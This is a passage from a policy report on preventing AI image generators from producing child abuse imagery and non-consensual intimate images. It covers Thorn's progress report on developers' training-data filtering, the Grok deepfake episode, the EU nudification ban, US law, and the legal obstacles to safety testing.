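Thorn's first annual progress report covers April 2024 to April 2025. These are the entries on training data from the three largest developers and two smaller ones:

| Company | What it reports | Does it mention separating children from adult sexual content? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Removes abuse imagery with classifiers and by matching files against known material | No |
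| Meta | Filters out abuse imagery, except in data that people have fully reviewed or that comes from platforms with standard screening | No |
| OpenAI | Removes abuse imagery and "other harmful content" | No |
| Metaphysic | Detects sexual content and separates it from pictures of children | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity from image data | Not directly, but removing nudity would have much the same effect |

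The three largest developers may do more than these entries show. OpenAI's "other harmful content" could include adult sexual images, which it filtered out for DALL·E 2, and removing those would also separate the two kinds of picture. Google refers readers to its own published documents. But the progress report doesn't show whether any of the three has carried out the recommendation.

The two companies that come closest are unusual. Metaphysic makes visual effects for film studios, trains only on footage the studios supply, and has people check every item. It reports that its detector for sexual content is about 95% accurate and that its age-estimation tools are generally less accurate. Mistral AI offered no image generator of its own at the time and relied on Black Forest Labs for pictures. Mistral's nudity filter could also miss some abuse material, as Thorn notes, because such material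 can include non-nude pictures of children.

The companies reported all of this themselves, and Thorn states that it did not verify or audit any of it. Thorn compared promises with actions only for companies that agreed to the comparison, and it published no comparison on training data for Google, Meta or OpenAI. It found no gap for Civitai, a site that hosts other people's models, because Civitai trains no models and so has no training data to clean. A promise about training data therefore requires nothing of a company that only distributes generators, although other parts of the pledge cover hosting.

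### How Grok turned ordinary photographs into sexual images

Grok, the AI assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on the social network X. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*, users created large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls and shared them directly on X after Grok's picture-editing feature came out in late December 2025.

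This was compositional harm in a deployed product. A photograph of a woman at a bus stop and a picture of a bikini are each harmless, but a realistic picture of that woman in a bikini, made and published without her consent, can humiliate her.

Component filtering would have helped little here, because the user's photograph supplies one of the two components. Even a generator trained on no images of the woman could copy her face and body from the upload. The developer could have removed swimwear and nudity from the training data, but a general-purpose generator trained without swimwear could not draw a beach holiday.

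Within weeks, in January 2026, the UK communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

X announced in the middle of that month that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction also applied to paying users, who became the only ones able to create or edit pictures through it. X described the restriction only as a technical measure, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had changed the model or added a check around it. Limiting the feature to paying users makes them easier to identify but doesn't affect what the generator can draw.

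### What the EU ban covers

The EU's new ban is an amendment to its AI Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, soon after the Grok case. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

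The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers two kinds of material. One is realistic pictures, video or sound showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other is child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system that generates either kind on the market if

- this is the system's intended purpose, or
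- the system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second condition applies to both general-purpose image generators and "nudification" apps, which are made to undress people in photographs. It covers what the finished product can do but does not require any particular safeguard. The regulation's introduction lists data cleaning, refusal training, prompt checks and filters on generated content as options. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

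The ban therefore covers compositional harm without using the term. If a generator has learned faces from portraits and bodies from pornography and readily combines them into a picture of a real person, it makes no difference that every training picture was legal. The same holds if the face comes from an uploaded photograph.

Nude pictures made without consent are even harder to detect than drug scenes. A classifier can look for clues that separate a pharmacy from a drug den, but the legality of a nude picture can depend on whether the person shown consented, which no filter can determine from the pixels. For systems meant to produce intimate pictures, the regulation's introduction therefore calls for reliable ways to collect and demonstrate that person's consent.

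The ban also excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. It doesn't cover an edited picture of an adult in a bikini if none of the listed body parts are exposed, so it leaves out many of the pictures that X's restriction was meant to stop. Other laws, such as national rules on image rights, may still apply. The ban would also cover few, if any, of the 51 TwoHamsters pairs. For example, a syringe beside white powder isn't sexual, and a banana with milk shows nobody's intimate parts.

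Fine-tuning can restore a missing concept to an open-weight model with little effort, so much depends on whether regulators consider it a "significant technical modification". If they do, a developer is responsible mainly for the model as released. If they don't, hardly any current open model with general drawing ability could pass. According to the regulation's introduction, later corrections also need only be reasonable for the way a company released the system, for example as open source.

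The Commission's guidelines on banned AI practices don't settle this question. They date from February 2025, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that they don't cover the new bans.

Violations of the EU ban can cost up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, depending on which limit applies, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. On 3 December, the day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission had meanwhile demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta on how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton (2026), in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*.

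### What US law covers

US federal law deals mainly with the images and the people who make or publish them. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The act applies regardless of how the image was made, but it sets no requirements for image generators or their training data. Most states also have laws on sexual deepfakes, aimed mainly at the people who make or share them.

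Federal law also bans child sexual abuse material. The definition that Creţu and colleagues quote combines sexually explicit conduct with a person under 18, and either element can be legal without the other.

| Rule | What it regulates | Which harmful combinations it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety by Design principles (voluntary) | Training data, testing and use, in general terms | Children with adult sexual content |
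| Thorn's recommended measures (voluntary) | The same stages, with specific methods | Children with adult sexual content |
| EU ban | What a finished system can generate, and its misuse | Intimate images without consent and child abuse imagery |
| Take It Down Act | Publication and removal of pictures | Intimate images without consent |

None of these rules specifically targets the stereotypes, religious insults and drug scenes in TwoHamsters. Whether a generator may produce them depends mostly on the company's policy and on other laws, such as hate speech laws, that apply to whoever publishes the image.

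### Why developers often can't test for the illegal result

A law that requires certain results is useful only if somebody can measure them. Testing an image generator directly for child abuse imagery means trying to produce illegal pictures. In Thorn's progress report, Meta states that US federal law forbids creating or attempting to create such material, even to test safety systems, which limits the company's tests. Google likewise tests only "to the extent legally permissible". It reports evaluating more than 700,000 model responses to hostile child-safety prompts in 2024, across text, sound and video as well as images. Google's entry gives no failure rate.

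Researchers face the same obstacle, so they use harmless stand-ins such as the child wearing glasses. Testing for each part separately, as Thorn suggests, also avoids producing the illegal picture, but it can only indicate a risk.

Even with legal permission, proving that a failure is rare takes many tests. If n independent test pictures include no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate r is below the value that solves

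(1 − r)^n = 0.05,

which is roughly r = 3/n. Three thousand clean pictures therefore show only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. To establish the rate of one in 20 million that would keep a user trying for 20 years, a tester would need about 60 million pictures without a single failure. The result would also hold only for prompts like the ones in the test.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that such work must still comply with other EU law. The new ban on abuse imagery also makes an exception for legitimate safety tests where national law recognises a defence for them. A company with staff in several countries may therefore have to check the criminal law in each.

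The UK government proposed a more direct solution in November 2025. An amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate abuse imagery. Authorised testers could measure how well a harmless stand-in predicts the real risk. They could publish the failure rate without releasing the images, and other researchers could use it to judge their own stand-ins.

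The obstacle to testing is much smaller for intimate pictures of adults. The EU ban applies only when there is no consent, so a developer can test a generator with photographs of adult volunteers who have explicitly agreed. Grok's developer could have run such a test before releasing the editing feature.

### Require a method or a result

A law could require developers to filter their training data, or it could prohibit the generator from producing certain pictures and let developers choose the method. Thorn's voluntary recommendation to separate two kinds of training picture concerns the method, while the EU ban mainly concerns what the generator produces.

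The best argument for prescribing a method is that inspectors can check it without producing anything illegal. They can run a developer's filter on a labelled set of ordinary photographs and measure how many children it misses. A small company would also know what it has to do, whereas different regulators could interpret "reasonable and adequate" very differently. Filtering also takes place before release, which matters for open-weight models.

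But a developer can follow the method and still fail to prevent the harm. Filtering out children gave little protection in the experiment by Creţu and colleagues, so a legal duty to do it could make models worse at generating pictures of playgrounds and mothers while giving the public a false impression of safety. Thorn itself warns that automated filters may be biased and may, for instance, detect abuse material less reliably when it shows children with dark skin. A filtering duty would also not prevent cases like Grok, in which the user supplies what filtering would have removed.

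A rule about what an image generator produces covers harmful images however they are made, including from uploads or combinations of legal training images. It lets developers choose the cheapest safeguard that works and replace it when a better one appears. Regulators can also apply it to a company that built its product on someone else's model and never handled the training data.

The main weakness of such a rule is that it needs a threshold, and the EU regulation gives no number for "sufficiently reduce". A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts would still allow 1,000 illegal pictures in a million attempts. Without lawful testing, a regulator may learn that a safeguard is inadequate only after victims have come forward.

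The EU's reference to the state of the art makes a developer's methods partly relevant to compliance. If most large developers kept depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in their training data, a regulator could argue that a company that didn't was falling short, even though the law never mentions this separation. The voluntary pledge might then carry some legal weight. For now, the published progress reports are too vague to show that separation is standard practice.

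For deepfakes of adults, a rule about results seems clearly better, because developers can test for them with volunteers. The choice is harder for child abuse imagery. Until authorised testing is widely available, regulators could require developers to publish the measured recall of their filters and the number of attempts a user needs to generate a harmless stand-in for such imagery. Neither figure would prove that a generator is safe, but the public would learn more from them than from a company's statement that it filters its data.
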